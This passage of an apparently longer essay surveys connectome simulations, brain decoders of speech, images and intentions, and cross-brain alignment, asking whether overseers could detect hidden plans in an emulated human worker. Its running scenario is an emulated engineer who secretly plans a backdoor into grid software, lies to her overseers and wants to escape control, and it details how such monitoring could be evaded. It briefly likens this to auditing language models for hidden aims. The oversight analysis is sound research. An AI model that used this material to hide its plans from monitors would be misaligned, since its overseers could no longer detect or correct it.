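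Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, and the program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain. It translates their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom", using rules that the team chose largely by hand. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate a fly's movements, then move the legs. The account describes the activity in the visual system as "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

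*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain model contributes much less than viewers would assume. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, similarly argues that the body's built-in stabilisers could turn random noise into steps. Andregg has replied that uploading comes in degrees.

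Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem by training a simulated worm brain to walk a fly's body. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton urges caution in interpreting this kind of work, and Shiu, who now works at Eon, concedes that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy". Brunton's team trained a network to translate the worm's neural activity into movements of the fly's legs, whereas Eon says it chose its translation rules by hand.

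A newer map of a male fly's nervous system includes the ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. The map prompted many online videos in September 2026, including one of a simulated fly brain playing the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said the model had overlearned one track and made little use of its visual input.

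An overseer could make the same mistake as the videos' viewers. If an emulated person behaves sensibly while recognisable patterns of activity appear on a screen, the overseer might assume that the patterns cause the behaviour. Software makes it easy to test this by changing the activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes, or by substituting a different brain model and seeing whether anyone can tell.

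### Predicting a brain and explaining it

Researchers have built models that predict neural activity in mice without copying the brain's wiring. The MICrONS project recorded tens of thousands of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then mapped the wiring of the same cubic millimetre of tissue. In papers from 2025, its researchers described an artificial network, trained on recordings from several mice, that predicted how their neurons would respond to new videos. It also made good predictions for kinds of images it had not trained on, such as patterns of moving dots.

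The MICrONS researchers could then run experiments on their model that would take too long in an animal. Earlier researchers had used similar models to design images for single neurons, and the living neurons responded strongly to them. The MICrONS researchers used theirs to separate what each neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. They compared the results with the real brain's wiring map and found that neurons that respond to similar features were more likely to connect than their positions alone would suggest.

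The model predicts how the mouse's neurons respond to a particular input, but it does not explain how they produce that response. It is a trained network whose internal units do not correspond to the mouse's cells, so understanding how it arrives at a prediction requires interpreting a second system. An explanation would identify the parts that produce the response and how it would change if they were different, as the account of the three inhibitory neurons does for the fly.

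Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, argues that neuroscientists could often do without explanations. He proposes training networks on long recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour until the networks are indistinguishable from the animal, perhaps even in being conscious. He estimates that recording 15 rodents for two years would yield about as much data as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. He points out that surgeons can already evoke emotions, images and even a desire to act by stimulating a patient's brain, without knowing in detail how the brain produces them. His theory is a conjecture, and nobody has built such a model of a whole animal.

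An overseer can already predict what an emulated person will do in a given situation by running a copy. Without an explanation of the behavior, however, she has to guess about situations she has not tried.

### What carries over to a human emulation

Researchers used the fly simulation to answer questions such as whether activating one group of cells makes another fire, and which cells in between are necessary. They could ask these questions because earlier experiments had identified the cells at both ends of the circuit. The close similarity between flies' brains also helped. Mineault notes that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex.

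Operators of a human emulation could probably trace the neurons that move the engineer's fingers as she types a command, but this would not tell them why she was typing it. She might enter the same command to repair the grid's software or to leave herself a hidden way in, and the difference would lie in activity far from any cell with a known role in sensation or movement.

If the operators suspected that a pattern represented the hidden plan, they could remove it, restart her from the same saved state and see what she typed. But they would first need a candidate pattern. Jonas and Kording had 25 known signals, and Shiu's group had the sugar cells and MN9. For human thoughts, the best source of candidates is living people, who can say what they are thinking while researchers record their brains.

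## Decoding what people see, imagine and say to themselves

A decoder is a statistical model that infers a mental content, such as a word or an image, from recorded brain activity. To build one, researchers need thousands of examples of brain activity paired with the content that the decoder should infer. The easiest way to get them is to choose the content, by playing a volunteer a story or showing her photographs. Results are therefore more numerous and stronger for things people saw or heard than for private thoughts.

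### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use oxygen, the body sends more oxygen-rich blood to them over the next few seconds, and the scanner picks up the change in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, used voxels 2.6 millimetres across and a new scan every two seconds. If the rest of the cortex is as dense as the cubic millimetre that researchers have imaged in detail, each voxel averages the activity of more than a quarter of a million neurons. A storyteller says about five words per scan, and the blood response lags the words by about six seconds. *Language Reconstruction with Brain Predictive Coding from fMRI Data* (2024) suggests that the last few words in each scan leave too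 little trace to recover.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields outside the head when many neurons are active together. It times activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, is cheaper but locates activity even less precisely. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, compared the two using recordings from 723 people who read or heard five million words. Words were easier to decode from MEG than from EEG, and from reading than from listening, and accuracy kept rising with more data.

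Surgeons can also place electrodes on the surface of the brain or insert arrays of tiny needles that detect the spikes of nearby cells. These recordings are precise in time and space but cover only a few small patches.

### How a decoder works

Most fMRI decoders for language follow a design from the University of Texas at Austin. A volunteer listens to many hours of stories in the scanner. A language model turns each stretch of the story into a list of numbers, its activations for that text, so passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. These numbers are the features x₁ to xₚ.

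Next, the researchers fit an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from the features. The predicted response of one voxel at time t is a weighted sum:

r̂(t) = β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + … + βₚxₚ(t)

The features include those of words from several seconds earlier, to allow for the slow blood response. The researchers choose the β's that minimise

Σₜ [r(t) − r̂(t)]² + λ(β₁² + β₂² + … + βₚ²)

where r(t) is the response that the scanner recorded. The first part is the prediction error. The second, with λ greater than zero, penalises large β's, and this penalty is what distinguishes ridge regression from the ordinary kind. Without it, two features that nearly always rise and fall together could get enormous weights of opposite sign, which would fit the noise in the training stories and fail on new ones. Researchers usually set λ by trying several values on parts of the data that they held back.

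The researchers can then decode a new recording R. They want the word sequence S that is most probable given R, and Bayes' rule splits this probability into two parts:

P(S | R) ∝ P(R | S) × P(S)

P(S) is how plausible the words are as English, according to a language model. P(R | S) comes from the encoding model, which predicts the activity R̂(S) that those words should cause. If the errors follow a bell curve,

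log P(R | S) = −½ (R − R̂(S))ᵀ C⁻¹ (R − R̂(S)) + constant

where C describes how the errors in different voxels vary together. The closer the prediction is to the recording, the higher the score.

The program can't score every possible story, so it builds one a few words at a time. At each step, it takes a short list of candidates, gets likely continuations of each from the language model, scores them against the recording and keeps the best for the next step.

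Other decoders run the regression in the opposite direction, from brain activity to features, and then turn the features into a picture or a sentence. Both approaches rely on a fairly simple relationship between the numbers inside artificial networks and brain activity, which does seem to exist. *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, for example, reports that a weighted sum of a language model's numbers for a picture's caption predicts activity across the higher visual areas of someone looking at the picture.

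### Stories from a scanner

In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published the Texas decoder, the first to produce continuous text from fMRI. They recorded three people for 16 hours each and, as The Decoder reported, built a separate encoding model for each person. The output tended to paraphrase what the person had heard. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) report in *The Capacity of Thought* that the original decoder scored 0.23 to 0.25 on a measure that is roughly the share of the decoder's words that also occur in the true text. They rebuilt the system and tested it on three other stories, where it scored 0.18 for one listener, and improvements raised this to 0.20.

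Antonello's group, which included Tang and Huth, used 20 hours of recordings per person, a larger language model for the features, and the combined output of up to 50 slightly different decoders. The average score for similarity of meaning rose from 16 to 23 standard deviations above chance. For one volunteer, the encoding model picked the right passage from over 140,000 alternatives in more than 30 percent of scans.

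The decoded text is worse than these statistics suggest. In one original passage, the narrator has no shoes and no wallet but is all right because she has her cigarettes, and she then describes living with someone who has a very bad temper. For the first volunteer, the decoder produced a story about a sleepless night and a cup of coffee, and for the second, one about people who have trouble finding jobs. The third volunteer's version had a narrator with no savings and an abusive, alcoholic father, which is recognisably close to the original. All three versions are fluent, and an overseer without the original could not tell which one to believe.

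### Photographs and remembered videos

Most image decoders use the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each spent 30 to 40 hours looking at photographs in a powerful scanner. *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion* (2023) uses ridge regression to convert the scan into the internal variables of an image generator. This generator makes a rough picture, which is then refined by a second generator of the kind that produces images from written prompts. *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (2023), which introduced the widely used system MindEye, trained a separate model for each person on 24,980 viewings and tested it on 982 photographs left out of training.

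Its successor, *MindEye2* (2024), was trained mostly on other people's scans and needed only an hour of data, or 750 viewings, from each new person. By October 2026, *Neurons++* had extended the approach to video, though its test for still images used the same photographs.

The tests are easier than an overseer's task would be. The training and test photographs all show ordinary scenes. Each volunteer looked directly at the picture for three seconds, and the researchers usually averaged the scans from repeated viewings before decoding them, which an overseer could not do with a passing thought.

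*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) came closer to decoding private thought. Six people watched short videos in a scanner and later recalled some of them from written prompts. Horikawa trained a linear decoder to predict a language model's features for the videos' captions from brain activity during viewing. A program then searched for a sentence whose features matched the decoded ones, starting from a meaningless placeholder. In each round, a second language model suggested replacements for one or more words, and the program kept the versions that matched best. After 100 rounds, the result was usually a sensible description.

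The decoder worked on remembered videos even though it had never trained on recall. It also worked almost as well when Horikawa excluded the brain's language areas, so the descriptions did not depend on volunteers silently putting the scene into words. This matters for an overseer because people do not think only in sentences.

### Inner speech

Some thoughts take the form of sentences. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with paralysis who had electrode arrays in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement, including speech. When the participants imagined saying a word, the pattern of cell activity was much the same as when they tried to say it aloud, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could therefore decode inner speech better than chance.

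Three participants then imagined whole sentences while the decoder ran in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got 14 to 33 percent of words wrong, depending on the person. For the two participants who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the error rate was 26 to 54 percent.

The group also looked for inner speech that participants hadn't been asked to produce. One participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she held the sequence in mind, the speech region carried information about all three arrows. It carried none when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she saw the same movements as a line drawing, which she probably remembered as a picture. The signal was stronger when the researchers asked her to memorise the arrows in words than when they asked her to picture them. A second participant showed similar but weaker effects. So even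 an excellent decoder of inner speech could miss a plan that someone holds in mind as an image.

In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes among distractors, without instructions on how to count. The decoded numbers tended to rise as the participants counted. Kunz and colleagues also asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of its output was gibberish. The researchers chose not to publish these sentences because they could not tell whether the sentences represented what the participants had thought.

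### The gap between perception and imagination

Horikawa and Kunz's group each tested their participants on both outward and imagined content. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* adds data from a different region, towards the back of the brain.

| Test | Seen or spoken | Recalled or imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Horikawa: identify a video out of 100 (chance 1%) | About 50% | Nearly 40% in the people who did best |
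| Kunz and colleagues: identify one of seven words (chance 14.3%), one participant | 97.9% | 72.6% |
| *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*: identify a word from a fixed list, one participant | 74% | 55% |

Imagined content is harder to decode in each case, but the size of the gap depends on the person and the method. In the last study, a decoder running live reached 79 percent on the same participant's inner speech but only 23 percent on a second participant's. In Kunz's study, the decoder identified words more reliably when one participant heard them than when that participant tried to say them. Horikawa's recall figures are based on averages over five attempts to remember the same video, although single attempts also gave usable results.

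Researchers asked everyone in the table to imagine something specific. This makes the gap measurable, but it also makes the figures a generous estimate of how well the same decoders would do on wandering thoughts.

### How much of the output comes from the brain

Language models write fluent English and image generators make sharp pictures with or without brain data, so fluent or sharp output is no evidence that a decoder works. Besides rebuilding the Texas decoder, Suvakovic's group fed fMRI data into a version of Llama 3.2, a modern language model, and had it pick the next word of a story from 100 options. It was right 43 percent of the time, against 1 percent by chance. Its accuracy was still 43 percent when the group replaced all the brain data with zeros, but fell to about zero when they instead removed the preceding words of the story. The model had therefore been predicting words from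 the text alone.

This was a small experiment with limited data, and its failure doesn't show that other decoders fail in the same way. The Texas group guards against the problem by defining chance as the score of text that a language model writes without brain data. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) avoids it by not generating text, because the score of any generated text would depend heavily on the generator. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) decodes only keywords from EEG and has a language model write the sentence around them. Its comparisons with control conditions suggest that the keywords carry information about the particular sentence.

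Controls can also test specific parts of the output. Horikawa shuffled the words in the finished descriptions to find out whether the relationships between words, as well as the words themselves, came from the brain. The shuffled versions matched the brain's features less well. When he trained decoders on shuffled captions, the same language model produced incoherent strings of words, so it was not imposing sensible sentences on whatever it received. Kunz's group took a similar precaution in the counting task by using a language model that treated each number as independent of the one before, so the model could not have made the numbers rise by itself.

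Horikawa's videos came from the web and mostly showed typical scenes, so he can't rule out that the method is biased towards ordinary events. For example, it might describe a man biting a dog as a dog biting a man.

This could be a serious fault for an overseer, who is looking for something unusual. Suppose the recording of an emulated engineer is 20 times more probable if she is thinking "I'll copy the access key" than if she is thinking "I'll check the access log". If the language model gives the second sentence a prior probability 100 times higher, then by Bayes' rule the decoder will favour the innocent reading by five to one. The overseer could adjust the model to make treacherous sentences more probable, but the decoder would then also find more treachery in innocent engineers. It would be safer to report P(R | S), the probability of the recording given the sentence, for each sentence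 and leave out the prior.

### Which limits an emulation would remove

Many of today's errors come from poor recordings. An emulation's operators would not have to wait for a blood response, rely on voxels that average a quarter of a million neurons, or miss brain regions that have no electrodes. They could also collect far more training data. Everything the engineer sees, hears, says or types passes through their computer, so each hour of her life would add an hour of labelled examples.

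Decoders could also improve without a better scanner, and Antonello and colleagues estimated by how much. They measured the gain in bits, each of which halves the number of passages that fit the recording. They estimated that a perfect encoding model would add at least 2.7 bits per scan, enough to narrow the candidates by a factor of about six, and that a better model of the noise would add at least 1.2. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from not knowing how brains represent meaning, which an emulation's operators would still have to work out.

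Operators would also have a new version of the noise problem. In a scan, the error in the encoding model's predictions comes partly from the scanner and partly from everything else on the person's mind. An emulation has no scanner noise, but while the engineer listens to a story she may also be worrying about the northern line. Volunteers have different stray thoughts each time they hear a story, so researchers can average them out. An exact replay of the emulation would repeat the same stray thoughts, so operators would have to run her many times with small differences to average them out. The mathematics would also have to change, because C would have about 4 × 10²¹ distinct entries if it covered every pair of neurons.

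Decoding has so far also depended on the person's cooperation. Antonello and colleagues note that volunteers could defeat the decoder by thinking about something else. Kunz's group showed that users of a speech implant could keep their inner speech private by locking the decoder until they thought of a keyword. An emulated engineer could not refuse to be recorded or lock a decoder that her operators controlled. She could still think about something else, but a decoder of present thoughts would then correctly show what she was thinking about instead.

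Even with an emulation, labelled private thoughts would still be scarce. A decoder can only report the kinds of content its examples contained. Horikawa told the people who wrote his captions to describe what was visible and leave out emotional reactions, and the decoded descriptions rarely mentioned emotion. A decoder trained on the engineer's sights, sounds and speech would likewise miss anything she never sees, hears or says. The decoder might work to some extent on her private thoughts, as Horikawa's did on recall. But *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* notes that decoders always do worse even when they move only between pictures and text, and nobody could measure how much worse they do on private thoughts.

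Horikawa suggests training decoders on people's own reports of their experience. With an emulation, operators could pause the engineer at random moments, start a copy each time and ask it what she had just been thinking. Thousands of such answers would make a far better training set than neuroscientists have ever had, at least for thoughts she doesn't mind sharing. If she were planning to leave herself a way back into the system, the copy would have the same plan and the same reason to lie about it.

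## Decoding intentions before a person acts

Researchers can check a decoded intention without relying on the volunteer's honesty, by comparing it with what she does a few seconds after the recording. This works only for intentions that people carry out promptly, so nearly all the evidence concerns button presses, sums and imagined movements.

The word "intention" covers several states that an overseer would want to tell apart. An emulated engineer might be preparing a movement, with her motor cortex already set to press a key. She might have just chosen to restart a server but not yet begun preparing a movement. She might be holding in mind a plan to copy the access key once her supervisor logs off. Or she might have a standing aim, such as getting beyond her employer's reach one day, while she thinks about something else. Researchers have decoded prepared movements well and simple choices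 less well, and the plans they have decoded lasted only seconds. Nobody appears to have decoded a standing aim while it was inactive.

### Movements that people prepare or imagine

Salvaris and Haggard (2014), in *Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales*, used a decoder on rhythms from the brain's movement areas to tell whether each of 12 people was about to move the left or right hand. The decoder was right more than 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. It worked on a timescale of less than a second, both when the experimenters chose the hand and when the participants did.

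Recordings from single cells come closer to what an emulation would provide. *Decoding motor imagery from the posterior parietal cortex of a tetraplegic human* (Aflalo, Kellis and colleagues, 2015) describes a 32-year-old man whose arms and legs had been paralysed for ten years. Surgeons had implanted two 96-electrode arrays in his posterior parietal cortex, a region between the areas for sensation and movement. One cell fired when he imagined moving his hand to his mouth, but not to his chin or ear.

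In the main task, a target appeared on a screen and vanished, and after a delay the man imagined reaching for it. A decoder using as few as 30 cells identified the target more than 90 percent of the time. The signal rose above chance, estimated by shuffling the data, within 190 milliseconds of the target's appearance and stayed high through the delay. Of 124 cells that responded to location, 19 percent encoded only the goal of the reach, 54 percent only its path, and the rest both. The goal signal therefore doesn't depend on the details of the movement, which makes it more like a plan. But the experimenters picked the target, and the man had no reason to hide it.

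Later work in this line has moved towards finer movements rather than longer plans. In *Decoding and geometry of ten finger movements in human posterior parietal cortex*, Guan, Aflalo and colleagues (2023) classified attempts to move individual fingers in two paralysed participants. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* reports that the relationships between one participant's neural patterns for different fingers stayed the same over many sessions. The recordings of inner speech from the supramarginal gyrus also come from the posterior parietal cortex, though they concern single words.

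### A private choice between adding and subtracting

Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, wanted to decode a choice without picking up a prepared movement. Eight people lay in an fMRI scanner. When the word "select" appeared, each of them privately decided whether to add or subtract the next two numbers. The numbers appeared 2.7 to 10.8 seconds later, followed by four possible answers, including the correct sum and the correct difference. The answers were in random positions, so nobody could prepare a finger movement during the wait. The researchers could tell from each person's answer which operation they had chosen.

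The researchers trained a separate decoder on each small sphere of brain tissue. The best location, in the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead), gave 71 percent accuracy during the wait, against 50 percent by chance. This figure probably overstates the method's accuracy slightly, because it comes from the best of many locations. The total activity there was the same for both choices and only its fine pattern differed, so an overseer could not have identified the choice from a display of which regions were active.

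Once people started calculating, the same location no longer revealed their choice, but another location further back in the brain did. An overseer who had learned to recognise a plan only while people were carrying it out could therefore look in the wrong place while they were still waiting to act.

### Choices decoded before people report making them

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues looked for signs of a choice before people knew they had made it. Participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half-second. Whenever they felt like it, they pressed a button with the left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. The group scanned 14 people and analysed the data from 12.

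Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, predicted which button a person would press about seven seconds before the reported decision. Because the blood response is delayed, the signal may have started up to ten seconds before. Accuracy was about 60 percent, against 50 percent by chance. The review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives a range of 55 to 60 percent. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and reached at most 57 percent.

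A 2013 study by Soon, He and colleagues replaced the choice between buttons with one between adding and subtracting. They scanned 22 people and analysed data from 17. Activity in two brain regions predicted the choice up to four seconds before the reported decision, with 59.5 and 59.0 percent accuracy. Chance was again 50 percent.

Critics pointed out that people do not choose at random, so the decoder might have been picking up the previous choice. In his dissertation, *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, Soon (2017) concedes that choices were not random and reports that the previous choice alone predicted the next one 62 to 64 percent of the time. But to predict the next choice with 60 percent accuracy this way, a decoder would have to identify the previous choice correctly about nine times in ten. Even in the motor cortex during the button press, decoding accuracy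 stayed below 80 percent. When the researchers relabelled the scans and tried to decode the previous choice directly, they found nothing.

This is a good defence of the brain signal, but it gives an overseer little reason to rely on the scans. Someone could have predicted a participant's next button press slightly better from a list of their past presses than from the scans.

### Leanings and random drift

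Another objection is that brain activity may predict a choice before the brain has made it. This argument began with the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage over the movement areas that starts a second or more before a spontaneous movement. In an experiment from the 1980s, Benjamin Libet found that the potential began at least 300 milliseconds before people reported an urge to move. Many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of the decision.

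Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the slow change is mostly random drift. In their model, a running total x stands for how close the brain is to moving. In each short time step it changes by

Δx = I − kx + cξ

where I is a constant push, because the person knows that she is supposed to move at some point, k is the rate at which the total leaks away, ξ is a new random number at every step, and c sets the size of the random part. The person moves when x reaches a threshold. Without the random part, x would level off where the push and the leak cancel, at I/k. With the values that fitted the data, this level lies below the threshold, so it takes a random upswing to set off a movement.

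Researchers see the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. In the model, each recording ends when x reaches the threshold. Since x changes gradually, it was usually already fairly high just before that. The average therefore climbs smoothly towards the movement, even though no decision had been made when the climb began. Schurger's group chose the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving, and the same parameters closely reproduced the average readiness potential of 14 people.

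The group also tested a new prediction. If activity is always drifting, people should respond fastest to a signal when their activity happens to be near the threshold. To test this, the group sometimes interrupted the wait with a click that meant "press now". The fastest third of responses followed a larger voltage change than the slowest third, and the difference was there before the click. Participants couldn't have been preparing for the click, because they had no way to predict it.

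The model covers only when people move, but it is easy to extend to which button they press by giving each button its own drifting total. Seven seconds before the press, the left button may happen to be ahead. It will often lose that lead, but the button that is ahead will still win more than half the time, so a decoder that detects the lead will predict the choice better than chance even though the person has not yet decided. Soon himself suggests that the two options may compete in roughly this way. *Determining Monkey Free Choice Long before the Choice Is Made* (Marcos and Genovesio, 2016) found that prefrontal activity predicted a monkey's free choice even before the stimulus that called for one, so the activity seems to reflect a leaning more than a decision.

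In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) reply that the evidence for random drift is only indirect. (Haynes also worked on the decoding experiments.) They show that the constant push contributes more to the total than the random part. When they ran the model 10,000 times, more than half the movements came in the first five seconds, while the push was still driving the total upwards. They also argue that a model with no randomness during the build-up could explain the data about as well.

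Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain activity became more consistent from trial to trial before actions people started themselves than before instructed ones, as if people were going through the same preparation each time. The simple drift model does not predict this, and could reproduce it only if the random input also shrank before the action. Researchers still dispute what the readiness potential reflects, according to *Probing for intentions*.

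The replies make pure chance a less convincing explanation of when people move, but they do not show that anyone had settled on a button seven seconds ahead. An accuracy of 60 percent could mean a weak leaning that the scanner measures well or a firm decision that it measures badly. Operators could tell which by restarting an emulated person many times from her state seven seconds before the press, using different random numbers each time. If she pressed the left button in 60 runs out of 100, she had only been leaning that way, but if she pressed it in nearly all of them, she had effectively decided.

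### How much a two-way prediction tells an overseer

When two options are equally likely and a decoder is right with probability p whichever one the person chose, each reading provides

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A perfect decoder provides one bit. At 60 percent accuracy, the result is 1 − 0.442 − 0.529, or about 0.03 bits. At the 71 percent that Haynes's group achieved, it is about 0.13.

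Suppose that the emulated engineer plans to leave herself a way back into the power grid's software. She could choose among 1,000 machines, 50 methods and 20 occasions, which makes a million possible plans. Identifying hers takes about 20 bits, as much information as nearly 700 readings at 60 percent accuracy. The readings would also have to be independent and cover different questions about the plan, such as whether the machine is in the first half of a list of the 1,000, because rereading the same yes-or-no answer would never provide more than one bit. And a real plan is open-ended, so nobody could give the overseer a full list of possibilities to begin with.

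Much of this weakness comes from the experiments. The parietal recordings did far better with 30 cells than fMRI did with whole regions, although the tasks were too different to compare directly. Language decoders also extract much more than 0.03 bits from a scan. If the engineer rehearses her plan in words, an overseer might have more success decoding her inner speech than looking for the intention itself.

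People in these experiments also mostly chose between equivalent movements, for no reason and with no consequences, as *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum* points out. It is unclear whether such early signals exist for decisions that people make for reasons, which would presumably include a decision to betray an employer.

### Aims stored in synapses

In the experiment by Haynes and colleagues, people held a plan for at most 11 seconds and had nothing else to do. Most plans have to last much longer, and Soon notes that keeping them out of mind in the meantime frees attention for other tasks. He adds that neuroscientists still understand little about how the brain represents these latent intentions.

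A latent aim can be invisible in recorded activity because a synapse affects the receiving cell only when the sending cell fires. Similarly, in an artificial unit, an input x of zero makes the product wx zero whatever the weight w is. A recording made while the sending cell was silent therefore contains no information about the synapse's strength. If an aim depends on synapses that routine work never uses, an emulated engineer with the aim and one without it could produce the same spikes during that work. Real brains rarely separate functions so cleanly, and stray firing might leave faint traces of the aim, but an overseer would have to know what to look for.

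Shulman's staged situations might evoke the aim if they included the right cue, and overseers could then decode the activity that followed. The engineer might think about getting away when a stranger offers to copy her elsewhere, but not when her supervisor asks whether she is happy at work. People who audit language models for hidden aims have a similar problem, because they do not know in advance which prompt will evoke one.

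To read the aim from the synapses instead, the overseers would need a decoder trained on synaptic strengths rather than activity. An emulation would at least let them collect training examples. They could start two copies of the engineer from the same saved state, ask one to check the northern line on Friday, and make an equally long remark about the weather to the other. Any difference between the copies' synapses a few minutes later would come from what they had heard and what they thought about it. The overseers could then run the first copy until Friday to confirm that she had kept the intention. Thousands of such pairs, with different errands, might show how her brain stores an instruction for later.

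Even then, each example would contain every synaptic strength in her brain, so a decoder could easily learn to rely on accidental differences between examples. The errands would also be recent, explicit and harmless. A wish to escape that grew out of years of small resentments might not have been stored at any one moment, so there might be no pair of saved states that differ only in whether she has it.

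## Why a decoder built for one brain fails on another

Researchers usually train a decoder on the same person they later test. The Texas story decoder was trained on 16 hours of recordings from each volunteer and worked only for the person who had supplied them, according to Doctrow's summary for the US National Institutes of Health, *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*. Overseers of several emulated employees would want to know how much of what they learn from one brain applies to the others, and how long it remains true of the first.

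### Coarse maps and fine patterns

When two people think about a dog, they use roughly the same brain regions, but the pattern of active cells within those regions differs. This is partly because no two brains have quite the same size or folds. Development adds more variation, because genes can lay out regions and rules for growth but can't specify each connection. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, and a list of the brain's synapses would take nearly three million times as many bits.

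Which cells come to represent a given thing through learning is partly arbitrary. The cells that respond to dogs probably do so because they happened to be well connected and easily excited when the person was learning about dogs as a child. Other cells could have served equally well, because the cells receiving their signals would also have adjusted through learning.

Maps of which words excite which voxels show a broad layout that people share and details that differ between them. In the maps in Tang and Huth's (2026) *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, concrete concepts lie near the areas for vision and touch, and abstract ones lie elsewhere, for example where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Towards the front of the brain, concepts form small, intricate patches. Tang and Huth note that people share a set of specialised regions but not their precise arrangement,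 and that the regions that represent meaning vary more between people than those for sensation and movement.

Overseers might be able to tell from the shared layout that an emulated engineer is listening to someone or moving her hand, but they would learn much less about what she is thinking. In the experiment by Haynes and colleagues, only the fine pattern revealed whether someone had chosen to add or subtract.

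The traditional way to compare brains is to stretch each scan until its folds match a standard template. This roughly aligns the large regions but not the fine patterns inside them.

### Rotating one brain's activity into another's

Functional alignment matches brains by how they respond, largely ignoring where the responses occur. James Haxby's group introduced the best-known method, hyperalignment, in 2011. *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) treats the activity at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension for every voxel. As someone watches a film, the point traces a path. Another viewer's path has much the same shape but a different orientation, because the same information is distributed differently across her voxels.

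To line up the paths, the researchers put each person's data in a table Bᵢ, with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel. They look for a rotation Rᵢ for each of n people that makes

Σᵢ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖, with M = (B₁R₁ + B₂R₂ + … + BₙRₙ) / n

as small as possible. M is the average of the rotated tables, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. In the standard version, each Rᵢ must be a pure rotation, though it may include a mirror reflection. Without some such restriction, the computer could multiply everyone's data by zero and report perfect agreement.

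Suppose that two people have only two voxels each, and that the numbers show activity above or below a voxel's average.

| Picture | First person | Second person | Second person after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| House | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Bicycle | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) | (5, 5) |

A simple decoder for the first person might name whichever of her three patterns is nearest. Applied directly to the second person, it would mistake the dog for a bicycle and the bicycle for a house. The responses to the dog and the house are enough to work out the rotation, which turns (x, y) into

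(0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y).

For the bicycle, which the calculation did not use, this gives (−0.6 + 5.6, 0.8 + 4.2) = (5, 5), so the first person's decoder now identifies it correctly.

The rotation works because the distances between pictures are the same in both people. Dog and house, for instance, are √50 apart in each. Haxby and colleagues argue that brains share these distances, and that the role of any single voxel matters much less. They report that the distances within a small area of the brain are very similar across people, though not identical.

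*Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* describes the extra steps needed to align real data, in this case from volunteers who watched a nature documentary. The researchers chose one viewer arbitrarily and rotated a second viewer's data to match. They averaged the two, rotated a third viewer's data to match the average, and continued until they had a template. Then they aligned everyone to the template again. They calculated the rotations from three quarters of the film and tested them on the rest. To avoid mixing signals from distant parts of the brain, they worked in small overlapping patches of cortex.

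*The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* describes an alignment that can use scans of people at rest, so they don't have to watch the same film. For each of 59,412 points on the cortex, the researchers calculated how closely its activity followed the average activity of each of 360 regions. They then matched points with similar profiles across people. Operators of an emulation could calculate such profiles from its activity on ordinary working days.

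Alignment can only match what people have in common. If the engineer associates her employer with an old injustice and the reference volunteers do not, the distances between her concepts will differ from theirs, and no rotation can remove the difference. An overseer may be looking for this kind of private association.

### Borrowing data from other people

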